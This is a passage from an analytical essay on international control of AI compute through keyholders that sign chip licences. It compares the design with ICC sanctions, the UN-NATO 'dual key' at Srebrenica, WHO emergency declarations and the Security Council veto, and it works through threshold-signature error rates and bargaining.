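Russia has used its criminal law against the same court. In March 2023 the judges issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Russia opened criminal cases against Khan and the judges involved, and put several of them on its wanted list, including Akane. Two permanent members of the UN Security Council have now taken action against her. In December 2025 a Moscow court convicted Khan and eight judges in their absence and sentenced them to prison.

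American sanctions are a stronger tool for now than Russia's convictions of court officials, because they affect officials' daily life in The Hague. Russia cannot make a Dutch bank close an account, and its convictions matter most when an official travels to a country that might arrest them for Russia. A keyholder's officers could face both, and perhaps Chinese measures too. In 2021, China banned several European politicians and researchers, and their families, from entering the country.

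### Lawsuits, the blocking statute and the December meeting

Three of the court's judges are suing the US government to overturn their sanctions and the executive order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. They may struggle to win, because American courts usually defer to the president on foreign policy, and foreigners abroad have weaker constitutional rights than Americans. In July 2025, a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates, on free-speech grounds. That ruling protected the advocates' work with the court but left the judges' sanctions in place.

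The European Union has a blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions and lets people who suffer losses sue for damages. The regulation covers a set of sanctions only after the EU adds them to it. Quell reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has called this step the "nuclear option" but has discussed with the European Commission how to take it quickly.

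The EU's blocking statute has a poor record of stopping companies from obeying American sanctions. The EU extended it to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, and many large European companies left Iran anyway. In 2021 the EU's top court ruled that a company could end a contract without giving a reason. If evidence suggests that the company was obeying the sanctions, the company must prove that it wasn't, but a careful company may leave no such evidence.

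In the bank example, suppose that closing the accounts carries a 50% chance of a €500,000 fine. The expected fine is €250,000, less than the €400,000 the bank saves, so the bank would still close them. The fine would have to exceed €800,000 to change its decision.

The court's members have so far agreed more on condemning the sanctions than on resisting them. Their executive committee, the Bureau, said in the ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions* that it wanted the sanctions revoked immediately. But seven countries announced in the year before the assembly that they would leave the court, and Chad cited the United States as a reason. Diplomats from the remaining members have discussed restricting the court's jurisdiction and giving up prosecutions of sitting heads of state.

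When the assembly opened on 30 November, van den Berg reported that members expected to choose who would lead any talks with Washington but were unlikely to agree on reforms. The United Kingdom rejected the sanctions in its speech (EconoTimes, *UK Rejects Sanctions Against ICC as States Parties Meet in The Hague*, 2026). On 3 December, Berendsen was still urging governments to prepare concrete measures (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands urges ICC member states to unite against US sanctions*, 2026). The eight-day meeting was still under way on 5 December.

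So far, the pressure seems to have influenced governments more than judges. That is a bad sign for a keyholder, because the governments that set its criteria could exempt a powerful state even if none of its officers gave in.

### A keyholder within reach

Suppose a keyholder has five officers in The Hague, each with a share of a compute key in a sealed signing device, and the United States adds the whole organization to its sanctions list. The devices can still produce valid signatures, but the keyholder may receive its requests through an American cloud service, and the devices may need software updates from an American supplier. If the cloud service cuts off the keyholder and the chips' licences last only a few days, chips around the world could stop before the staff set up a replacement.

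The keyholder would have one advantage over the ICC, because American developers would need its licences. If the United States sanctioned the keyholder, asking it for a licence would probably break American law, so the sanctions would shut down the United States' own locked chips. The United States could avoid this by exempting American developers, while leaving foreign developers unsure whether requesting approval counted as "material support".

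The United States could also sanction the officers one at a time, as it did at the ICC. In the first section's example, each officer had a 10% chance of capture, and a 3-of-5 rule kept the chance of wrongful release to 0.9%. If the threat of sanctions raised each officer's chance of capture to 30%, the chance of wrongful release would rise to about 16%. If only two of the five had banks, property or relatives that the sanctioning state could reach, and the other three stayed at 10%, the chance of wrongful release would be 3.7%. These figures assume that the officers give in or hold out independently, which is optimistic if they all see the same colleague lose a bank account.

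Several defences could help:

| Defence | What it would protect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Signing devices and servers that can run for months without outside support | The ability to sign | They will eventually need parts and updates, often from the same few countries |
| Accounts at the host country's central bank, with salaries paid in advance | The officers' income | Shops, landlords and airlines may still refuse an officer's business |
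| A blocking statute that applies as soon as a state lists an officer | Access to ordinary banks | Banks can find other reasons to close an account |
| Officers with no close family or property in the leading AI states | The officers' relatives and savings | Fewer qualified candidates, and foreign banks may still comply |
| Threshold signatures that hide which officers signed | Individual officers | A state can list all five, and a captured officer can hide too |
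| Substitute officers and spare key shares in other countries | Continuity if officers resign | The substitutes can see what happened to the people they replaced |

The United States said it listed two judges in December 2025 because of how they had voted. Hidden signatures would have removed that reason, but would not have prevented the listing of the whole court ten months later. Officers would also need protection after leaving office.

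A treaty could go further and suspend licences for the chips of any state that sanctioned an officer. This would be a stronger deterrent than anything the ICC has, at least until that state obtained enough unlocked chips. But it would stop the work of developers who had done nothing wrong, and a government could call the suspension proof that the keyholder was abusing its power.

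## How fast international bodies have decided in emergencies

A keyholder with honest, well-protected officers can still fail by deciding too slowly. The nearest thing to a real test is the "dual key" over NATO's air power in Bosnia from 1993 to 1995, which required both a UN official and a NATO commander to approve an attack. The World Health Organization (WHO), which declares international health emergencies, has usually taken much longer than that to decide.

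### Two keys over Bosnia

In 1993 the UN Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other Bosnian towns "safe areas" to protect them from Bosnian Serb forces. The commander of the UN peacekeepers estimated that he needed about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks. The Council settled for 7,600 and the threat of air power.

NATO had the aircraft, but the UN had lightly armed troops on the ground who would suffer any retaliation. On 9 August 1993 NATO's governing council agreed that the UN Secretary-General would authorize the first use of air power. After that, the UN and NATO military commanders would both have to agree to each air strike, a 2-of-2 threshold rule. The United States had tried to avoid giving the Secretary-General a veto, an American official recalled in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), a report on a conference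 of people who took part in the decisions.

The British general Rupert Smith commanded the UN troops in Bosnia in 1995. In the conference transcript *International Decision Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), he says that any military college would throw out a student who proposed putting two forces under different political control in the same space. NATO's liaison officer made the same point by giving Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's Special Representative, a plate inscribed "Duel Key".

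The arrangement worked at first. In February 1994, after a mortar shell killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market, NATO gave the Serbs ten days to move their heavy weapons away from the city, and they mostly complied without a strike. But when NATO aircraft attacked Serb forces near Goražde that April, the Serbs took about 150 UN personnel hostage. When NATO struck again in May 1995, they took more than 400. General Bernard Janvier, who commanded all UN forces in the former Yugoslavia, then said he would use air power only as a last resort.

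### One request, hour by hour

The Serbs attacked Srebrenica on 6 July 1995. The Dutch battalion there could ask for close air support, which meant air attacks to protect UN troops under fire. Requests went through Tuzla and Sarajevo to Janvier and Akashi in Zagreb. Officers in Sarajevo discouraged requests on 6 and 8 July because they thought Janvier's conditions had not been met, so Zagreb never received them. On 9 July the UN warned the Serbs that it would call in aircraft if they attacked a new Dutch blocking position south of the town.

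The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999) gives the times of what followed:

- **10 July, about 18:30:** Serb infantry appeared above the town. The Dutch commander requested close air support, and Tuzla and Sarajevo approved.
- **19:00:** Janvier's staff told him that aircraft could be ready within an hour and could operate at night.
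- **19:35:** The Serb infantry fell back. Janvier soon asked for pilots to wait in their cockpits, and had an aide ask the Dutch defence minister what his government wanted. It would apparently accept whatever Janvier decided.
- **21:35:** Janvier heard that the fighting had stopped. He decided to wait until morning because of the darkness and the risk of hitting friendly troops. The Dutch commander agreed that aircraft would not be useful at that moment.
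- **About midnight:** The Dutch commander told the town's leaders that NATO would launch a massive air strike at 06:00 unless the Serbs withdrew.
- **11 July, 07:00:** The Dutch troops sat in their bunkers waiting for the strike. Their superiors were waiting for them to report a new attack.
- **07:45:** The Dutch apparently sent another request. It reached Sarajevo at about 10:00, perhaps after a delay over an incomplete form, the wrong form or a broken fax line. Sarajevo then asked for more targets.
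- **About 11:00:** The request reached Zagreb, and the Serbs resumed their attack. The NATO aircraft, in the air since 06:00, had to refuel in Italy and would not be available again until about 14:00.
- **12:17:** Akashi approved the request.
- **14:07:** The Serbs raised their flag in the town.
- **14:40:** Two NATO aircraft dropped two bombs.

The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees if the bombing continued. The Dutch defence minister asked Akashi to stop it, and he did. Over the following days, Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys.

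Approval came almost 18 hours after the evening request, but only 77 minutes after the attack resumed. Janvier treated the overnight lull as a reason to wait, though it was probably his best chance to prepare. He and Akashi finally signed a form sent from Sarajevo on 9 July, so the morning's paperwork problems did not affect their decision.

The chain of command also made refusal more likely than it would have been with only the two keyholders implied by "dual key", because any officer in Tuzla or Sarajevo who could turn down a request was in effect another keyholder. If four people must agree in turn, and each has a 20% chance of refusing a legitimate request, the request fails 59% of the time. The people at the top may not know that a request was made. On 10 July a UN official briefed the Security Council without mentioning the earlier Dutch requests, apparently because nobody at headquarters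 had heard of them.

### Was the key to blame?

The case for blaming the key rests mainly on the four days before those 18 hours. Captured documents suggest that the Serbs had planned only to shrink the safe area, and decided to take the town on 9 July, after meeting little resistance. By then officers in Sarajevo had discouraged at least two requests. Prompt air attacks might have changed the Serbs' minds. But a survivor, Muhamed Duraković, told the conference that the Serbs had long intended to clear eastern Bosnia of Muslims. If so, a few bombs might only have postponed the attack.

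The other reading is that the UN officials were doing what the governments with troops in Bosnia wanted. Bucknam's study of the UN and NATO commanders, *Responsibility of Command* (2003), explains that these governments strongly opposed bombing because the Serbs could retaliate against their soldiers. Before the May strikes, Smith phoned their capitals to warn them about hostages, and they told him to go ahead. He recalled that they had changed their minds two bombings later. On 28 May, President Clinton's advisers agreed to an unannounced, indefinite pause in the bombing. The Dutch prime minister, Wim Kok, said nobody told his government, although its troops were in Srebrenica.

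Even so, the UN key made some difference. The Spokesman-Review reported that in June 1995 NATO's regional commander asked to strike a Serb air base and Janvier refused. The UN also acknowledged in its report that its senior officials were deeply reluctant to use air power because they feared entering the war, losing control of the bombing, disrupting aid and endangering their troops. It found no evidence that Janvier had promised to stop air strikes in return for the hostages' release.

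The UN set such a strict test for using air power because of governments' fears, and the long chain of approval made the test harder to meet. If the UN had sped up approval without relaxing the test, it might only have refused sooner.

### A general with the key

The governments changed their position after Srebrenica fell. At a meeting in London on 21 July, Western ministers threatened a substantial response to any attack on Goražde. NATO then authorized air strikes for as long as the UN and NATO commanders both thought necessary, and later extended this to the other safe areas. Akashi worried that strikes would become almost automatic. The Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, overruled him and gave the UN key to Janvier, so military commanders now held both keys.

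On 28 August, shortly after 11:00, a mortar shell killed 37 people at the same Sarajevo market. Janvier was away, so Smith had the UN key. He first had to get a group of UN soldiers out of Serb-held territory, and he avoided publicly blaming the Serbs until the soldiers had left. At about 20:00 he turned his key without consulting his superiors or the countries that had supplied troops. UN headquarters found out six hours later.

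The bombing began at 03:00 on 30 August. It helped bring about a peace agreement that November, as did a Croatian offensive, ground artillery and American diplomacy.

Smith's decision took nine hours, half as long as the approval at Srebrenica. But by then the governments had agreed on a policy and few UN troops were still exposed, advantages that Janvier had lacked in July. When one officer decides alone, the outcome can also depend on who is on duty. That may have mattered here, because Smith held the key that day and had argued for firmer action since the spring, while Janvier had insisted on negotiation.

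Once Smith had turned the key, the UN could not easily withdraw its approval. Akashi told the Serb leadership that UN officials could not stop the operation. A keyholder that approved a long licence would have the same difficulty withdrawing it if it learned something new a day later.

### Declaring a health emergency

The WHO's Director-General can declare an international health emergency after consulting the affected country and a committee of outside experts. The declaration carries formal recommendations to governments and is supposed to prompt them to act, but it does not lock or unlock anything. It can also lead other countries to restrict travel and trade, so governments often dislike declarations about outbreaks in their own countries.

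The WHO reported an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. Eight days later the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called the outbreak's spread unprecedented, and in June it said the epidemic was out of control. Internal documents that the Associated Press later obtained show that WHO staff discussed declaring an emergency that month. A memo on 10 June warned that the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act.

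The Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency on 8 August, after 138 days and 932 reported deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. It recommended an intermediate level of alert so that the WHO could raise concern without declaring a full emergency.

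The WHO still had no such alert when it learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly on whether COVID-19 was an international emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited until 30 January, after a second meeting, to declare one. By then, confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818 in a week, partly because of more testing.

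A 2021 review led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded that the WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency when its expert committee first met. It also found that many governments did little in February 2020, after the declaration. An earlier declaration would have given governments another week, but they might not have used it.

The WHO's emergency committee only advises the director-general, so a split among its members doesn't have to delay a decision. In July 2022 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared mpox an emergency although nine members were against it and six were in favour.

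Amended health regulations took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, such as the United States. The amendments add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", but no intermediate one, and they set no deadline for the Director-General's decision. The new level may make the most serious warnings clearer, but it does little about the reluctance that delayed the Ebola declaration.

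### How much computing fits into a delay

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed they assume for H100 chips, a cluster of 50,000 would reach that limit in about five and a half hours. Large clusters lose some speed to communication between chips, so these are upper estimates:

| Decision | Start of the clock | Time taken | Computing by 50,000 chips in that time |
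|---|---|---|---|
| UN key, August 1995 | Shell hits the market | 9 hours | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| UN key, July 1995 | Evening request from Srebrenica | 18 hours | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| WHO, COVID-19 | Committee splits | 7 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| WHO, Ebola | WHO reports the outbreak | 138 days | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

If chips ran until someone ordered them to stop, even Smith's nine hours would be too slow to keep a forbidden run on this cluster below the limit. If chips instead needed licences that expired, a slow decision would interrupt the users' work. With three-day licences, a committee that took a week to decide on a renewal would stop the chips for at least four days.

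Many compute decisions would not be this urgent. A developer planning a three-month run could apply weeks ahead, and the IAEA's Board took less than two months to find North Korea in non-compliance in 1993. The hard cases would be sudden ones, such as a coup in the country that hosts the chips or a hospital network whose licence is about to lapse during a dispute.

### Triggers agreed in advance

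A keyholder's treaty could list events that automatically trigger a decision. For example, chips might stop once they had done more computing than their licence allowed. This would be almost instant, and no government could gain by pressuring an officer to delay.

People adapt to a known trigger. In 1993 the UN commander in the former Yugoslavia wanted to keep his criteria for air attacks secret, because the warring parties might otherwise attack just below the threshold. On 9 July 1995 the UN warned the Serbs that it would use air support if they attacked its blocking position at Srebrenica, and they tried to go round it. The United Nations report suggests that the warning's wording may have led them to think they could safely attack the town's defenders.

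A developer could similarly split one forbidden run into several that each stay under the limit, and the trigger would then allow a wrongful release. Secret criteria would make this harder, but honest developers would not know how to comply. A captured officer could also invent a criterion to suit a patron.

Triggers based on suspicious behaviour would catch more evasion but cause more wrongful refusals. Suppose that one of every 1,000 workloads is dangerous, and that a trigger stops 90% of dangerous workloads but also 2% of harmless ones. The trigger would stop about 20 harmless workloads for each dangerous one. Automatic stops therefore make sense mainly when they are based on simple facts that a chip can measure, with quick human review for everything else.

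### A duty officer

The keyholder could instead have one officer on call at all times with authority to decide alone. Smith's decision in August 1995 and Tedros's in 2022 show that one person can act when a larger group would hesitate. But delegation does not guarantee a decision. On the morning Srebrenica fell, Boutros-Ghali offered Akashi the authority to call in air strikes, and Akashi declined it.

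Letting one officer decide alone also removes the protection of a threshold. At the individual error rates used earlier, the chance of wrongful release would rise from 0.9% under a 3-of-5 rule to 10%, and the chance of wrongful refusal from 5.8% to 20%.

The risk could be even higher if five officers took turns and a developer could choose when to apply, because the developer could wait for the shift of an officer it had captured. The chance that at least one of the five is captured is 41%, the same as under a 1-of-5 rule.

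The officer should therefore have only a limited power, such as pausing a workload for up to 72 hours while the full panel meets. A captured officer could then obstruct a rival for three days but could not approve a dangerous run. The treaty would also have to forbid a second pause on the same grounds, or a series of captured officers could keep a cluster idle indefinitely.

### A safe default while the panel decides

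In Bosnia, aircraft did not attack by default, which was safe for the peacekeepers' governments but disastrous for the people of Srebrenica. A keyholder would also have to ask who would be harmed by waiting.

Waiting is usually the safer default for a new training run. A week's delay adds about 8% to a three-month run, and developers can plan for it. Stopping a run already under way is somewhat more disruptive, but developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, so they would lose time but little work.

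Stopping chips that serve a hospital network or a power grid could do immediate harm. Those chips could keep running for a grace period, perhaps limited to models and tasks that the keyholder had already approved. Without those limits, 50,000 chips could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a week, roughly ten times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. Even a restricted grace period would give a week of computing to a faction that had seized the cluster to run an already approved model.

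A long grace period would also give some panel members a reason to delay. The state whose chips were still running would want to put off a decision, as would its rivals if the chips had stopped. The duty officer's 72-hour pause could cut short a dangerous grace period, but the panel would still have to decide after three days.

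## The Security Council veto as a model for keys held by states

The main attraction of giving compute keys to states is that a government would find it much harder to dismiss, sanction or outlast a great power than an international official. The closest existing model is the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members, known as the P5 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), can veto a decision. Eighty years of votes there show how states behave when each can block all the others.

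### Nine votes and no objection

The Council has 15 members: five permanent members and ten states that the General Assembly elects for two years. A resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. The UN Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members", as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* notes, but in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. Procedural questions, such as whether to discuss a subject, need only nine votes from any members.

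The founders accepted a veto limited to the great powers in 1945 largely because the League of Nations had failed without one. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) explains that any member of the League's council could block action, which led to gridlock, and that the United States never joined. The new limit would reduce gridlock and give the great powers a reason to stay. These powers would also supply most of the soldiers for any enforcement, and they said they could not be expected to act on decisions they had not agreed to. Smaller states objected that the veto violated the equality of states and would freeze the power relations of 1945. Tom Connally, an American senator, told their delegates that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his copy of the draft.

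The permanent members can also block any attempt to remove their veto, because no amendment to the Charter takes effect until all five ratify it. A compute panel would be just as hard to reform. Its members could distribute new shares of the key to a different set of states without changing the chips, but any state whose share was essential could block this by refusing to take part.

### A 39-of-45 key

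The Shapley-Shubik index is one measure of how much power the veto gives. It is based on every order in which the 15 members could join the supporters of a resolution, one at a time. In each order, the member whose arrival first gives the resolution enough support to pass is pivotal. A member's index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

An elected member is pivotal only if exactly eight members have joined before it, and those eight are all of the P5 and three other elected members. There are 84 ways to choose three from the other nine elected members. The eight can arrive in 8! orders and the remaining six in 6!, so the index is

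84 × 8! × 6! / 15! = 0.00186

The ten elected members therefore have about 0.019 between them, which leaves 0.981 for the P5, or 0.196 each. *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) gets almost the same figures by another method.

By this measure a permanent member is about 100 times as powerful as an elected one, but Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, notes that other indices give much smaller ratios. The Banzhaf index counts the winning groups that would lose if a given member left. There are 848 such groups for each permanent member and 84 for each elected one, a ratio of about ten to one. The Deegan-Packel index, which uses only groups in which every member is needed, gives 2.5 to one. None of the three indices accounts for politics, so an alliance of the United States and Russia counts as no less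 likely than one of the United States and Britain.

The Council's voting rule can be reproduced with a threshold key. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) shows that the rule is equivalent to giving each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, and requiring 39 of the 45 votes. A compute key could be split into 45 shares, with the same distribution and threshold. The five permanent members and any four elected members would together hold exactly 39 shares. If one permanent member refused, the other 14 states would hold only 38.

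With the invented error rates from the first section, this key would result in a wrongful release about once in eight million requests and a wrongful refusal about 67% of the time. The elected members add a good deal of protection against wrongful releases but barely affect wrongful refusals, nearly all of which come from the P5.

Permanent members of the Council can abstain without blocking a resolution, and a key modelled on the veto would lose this useful feature. In October 2025 the Council renewed its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara with Russia abstaining. A chip counts only signatures, so with a 39-of-45 key Russia's abstention would have ended the mission. The panel could let members sign a statement of "no objection", but a government that did not want to be seen consenting might withhold that too. A central office could instead collect objections and sign if none arrived,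 but then the office would be the real keyholder. A compute panel would therefore probably deadlock more often than the Council does.

### The veto record

The website SCProcedure, which tracks the Council's procedure, counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026 in its *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Vetoes of the same draft by different members count separately, and the total leaves out two vetoes on the appointment of a Secretary-General.

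| Permanent member | Up to 1989 | From 1990 to 7 April 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 114 | 42 | 156 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |

In the early decades the Soviet Union cast most of the vetoes, many of them to keep out countries it expected to side with the West. The United States cast its first veto in 1970 and from then on used the veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. China has used the veto more since 2007, always together with Russia.

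Vetoes became rarer after the Cold War and then increased again. Security Council Report's figures average 1.2 vetoed drafts a year from 1990 to 2014 and 3.7 a year from 2015 to 2024. In 2025 the United States vetoed two drafts on Gaza that the other 14 members supported, and Russia vetoed two amendments to a resolution on Ukraine. The UN's own list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, includes the American vetoes but omits the Russian ones. In 2026 Russia and China jointly blocked one proposal by early April and another in September, and Russia alone blocked a third in October.

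These figures leave out drafts that nobody put to a vote because a veto was certain. In 1999 NATO's members expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto the bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, so they bombed without the Council's authorization and no veto was recorded. Diplomats call an expected veto that prevents a vote a pocket veto, and nobody knows how many there have been. With compute keys, developers might stop asking for licences that they expected one state to refuse, and the panel's record would then make it look more willing to grant licences than it was.

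Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate most vetoes within ten working days. Every permanent member that has cast a veto since then has voluntarily explained itself there. The debates cannot overturn a veto, and permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. Publicity may have prevented some vetoes, but it is clearly not a strong restraint.

### Two rejected alternatives

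The first serious attempt to limit the veto concerned nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement.

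The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy nuclear weapons before setting up any controls. It also refused to give up its veto in a UN where the United States had far more allies. The commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The order of events was a large part of the problem. The United States would have kept its bombs while the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspectors and gave up its own programme. A compute agreement would raise the same suspicion if the leading state could keep its unlocked chips until everyone else had installed locks.

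Khrushchev tried to extend the veto to the UN's staff. In September 1960 he proposed replacing Hammarskjöld with three people, one each from the Western, communist and neutral states. All three would have had to agree before acting, so each bloc could have vetoed the secretariat's daily work as well as the Council's resolutions. Hammarskjöld told the General Assembly that it would be easy to resign or to give in to a great power. He said he would stay as long as the smaller states wanted him to, because they needed the UN's protection and the great powers did not.

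In 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a similar trio to run inspections under a nuclear test ban. The United States and Britain refused because the communist member could have blocked any inspection of Soviet territory. After Hammarskjöld died that September, the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a trio and accepted U Thant as his successor.

As a key scheme, Khrushchev's plan is a 3-of-3 rule. With the same invented error rates, it would wrongly release compute 0.1% of the time and wrongly refuse it 49% of the time. The smaller states' objection would also apply to a compute panel, because a state outside the three blocs would have nobody to appeal to if all three agreed to refuse compute to its developers.

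### The default decides whom a veto serves

A veto blocks a decision, so its effect depends on what happens if the Council does nothing. The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, and any permanent member can keep them in force by vetoing a resolution to lift them. But the panel of experts that investigated violations needed a new mandate every year. Russia vetoed its renewal on 28 March 2024, while the experts were investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. Russia had wanted an expiry date for the sanctions themselves, but other members would not agree. The panel closed at the end of April, and the sanctions stayed in force.

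The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal knew that Russia or China might veto any attempt to restore sanctions, so they reversed the default. Under the clause known as snapback:

1. A party to the deal tells the Council that another party has seriously broken it.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it does not, the old sanctions return automatically.

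Any permanent member could veto the resolution in the second step, but none could veto the sanctions' return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process on 28 August 2025 and did not need a veto. SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025) records that a draft to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes on 19 September, and that a week later a Russian draft to delay their return also got only four. The sanctions came back on 27 September.

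Russia and China say that this was invalid because the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had not properly used its procedure for settling disputes. China also blames the United States for leaving the deal in 2018 and later attacking Iran during negotiations (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)). Russia adds that the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025 and that this took the subject off the Council's agenda (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)).

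The Europeans have the better argument about the text, because it required only a notice from a party to the deal and they had never left the deal. The United States had a much weaker case when it tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving, and 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected that attempt. But Russia and China can refuse to enforce the sanctions even if the Europeans are right about the law.

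A chip would enforce a snapback without other states' cooperation, but somebody would still have to decide which notices it accepted. If the chip accepted a notice from any original party, the American notice would have worked in 2020. If it accepted only notices that the whole panel had approved, one state could block the snapback.

The restored Iran sanctions now have both kinds of default. They stay in force unless the Council passes a new resolution to lift them, which the United States could veto. The mandate of their panel of experts, however, was due to end on 26 September 2026 unless the Council renewed it. Nine days before that date, 11 members voted for renewal, but Russia and China voted against and vetoed it (Lederer 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*), so the sanctions remain in force with no UN panel monitoring them.

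A keyholder would have the same weakness if its inspectors' mandate needed regular renewal, because a state with a veto could block the renewal and leave the panel to sign licences without inspections. A mandate that lasts until the panel votes to end it would be safer, but a state with a veto could then block that vote. The Council's sanctions on Iraq after 1990 had no end date, and the United States and Britain could keep them in place for years after other members wanted to relax them.

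### An expiring licence in Western Sahara

The UN's mission in Western Sahara shows what can happen when an approval expires and two veto holders disagree about the terms for renewing it. Morocco controls most of the territory, and the pro-independence Polisario Front claims it. The mission began monitoring the ceasefire in 1991 and depended on regular renewals.

The October 2025 renewal text took Morocco's autonomy plan as the basis for talks, and was mild enough for Russia to let it pass. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, describes a stronger American draft a year later, which called autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the only feasible solution and would have replaced the peacekeepers with a political mission in April 2027. Russia vetoed it on 30 October 2026. A Russian draft that only extended the mission for a year then failed,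 with three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions.

The mission stopped work two days later. The Russian and US drafts would both have kept it going until at least the following spring. Morocco, which had no vote, welcomed the result (ABC News' *UN’s peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026)). Gaston (2026), in *Beyond the Veto*, warns that the UN is losing its ability to monitor the ceasefire line and calm tensions there. She also thinks divisions among the permanent members have made the Council much less likely to maintain its other missions.

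Suppose a panel of states renews the licences of every locked chip in the world with a single signature, and each of the five permanent members of the Security Council has a veto. Any of the five could stop everyone's chips, including its own, by blocking renewal, and demand concessions for starting them again. A permanent member with a grievance about Taiwan, Ukraine or trade could raise it whenever the licences were about to expire.

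The price of a signature would depend on how much each state needed the chips. Suppose a stoppage costs the leading AI state $1 billion a day and a trailing state $100 million. If the trailing state withholds its signature, an agreement to restart is worth $1.1 billion a day to the two combined. The leader would have to pay $450 million for each day of licence to split this gain equally. If the trailing state had enough unlocked chips to lose nothing, an equal split would require a payment of $500 million. The veto would therefore be worth most to a permanent member with little AI industry of its own, such as Russia.

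A state would at least hesitate to refuse a licence if doing so also shut down its own data centres, whereas Russia gave up nothing when it vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel. Giving each developer a separate licence would limit the damage from one refusal, but it would also let a state refuse licences to its rivals while its own chips kept running. The rivals would presumably retaliate when that state's licences came up for renewal.

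### When the suspect has a veto

Permanent members have often used the veto to protect their own military actions. The Soviet Union vetoed draft resolutions on its interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Britain and France did the same over Suez in 1956, the United States over Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, and Russia over its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If chips ran until the panel ordered them to stop, a permanent member training a forbidden model could veto the order.

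Expiring licences remove this problem, because a state can use its veto to block a licence but not to issue one. A faction that took over the American government would inherit the American veto and could shut down everyone else's locked chips, but it would still need signatures from China, Russia, Britain and France to run its own. This is the strongest argument for a panel of states, and no secretariat could offer as much protection. The protection lasts only while the faction's chips are locked and the other four states would rather stop the faction than make a deal with it.

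The veto gives much less protection against the five permanent members acting together. They might agree to keep the most advanced AI for themselves and refuse to sign for anyone else, and other states could not force them to sign. If the five wanted to approve something dangerous, seven of the ten elected members could stop them by withholding their shares, but each would be under heavy pressure to give in.

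A compute treaty could include its own snapback to try to get around the veto. Any party could accuse another of cheating, and the accused state's chips would stop after 30 days unless the panel voted to keep them running. The accused state could not veto the stoppage, and honest developers in other countries could keep working. But a false accusation would be very damaging, because the accuser could veto the vote to keep the chips running. The five permanent members accepted snapback in 2015 because it was aimed at Iran, which has no veto. Under a compute treaty, the United States and China would each have to accept a snapback aimed at its own chips. The Soviet Union refused a very similar arrangement in 1946.

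## Majorities against great powers in one-state-one-vote organizations

A keyholder could avoid the deadlocks of the Security Council by giving every member state one vote and no state a veto. But a majority could then change the keyholder's purpose. States might create it to stop dangerous training runs, and most of them might later want it to refuse licences to a country at war, or to charge data-centre owners a fee to help poorer countries. Majorities have redirected several international organizations against the wishes of a powerful member. In October 2025 the United States showed that a great power can also split a majority before it votes.

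### Israel's credentials at the IAEA

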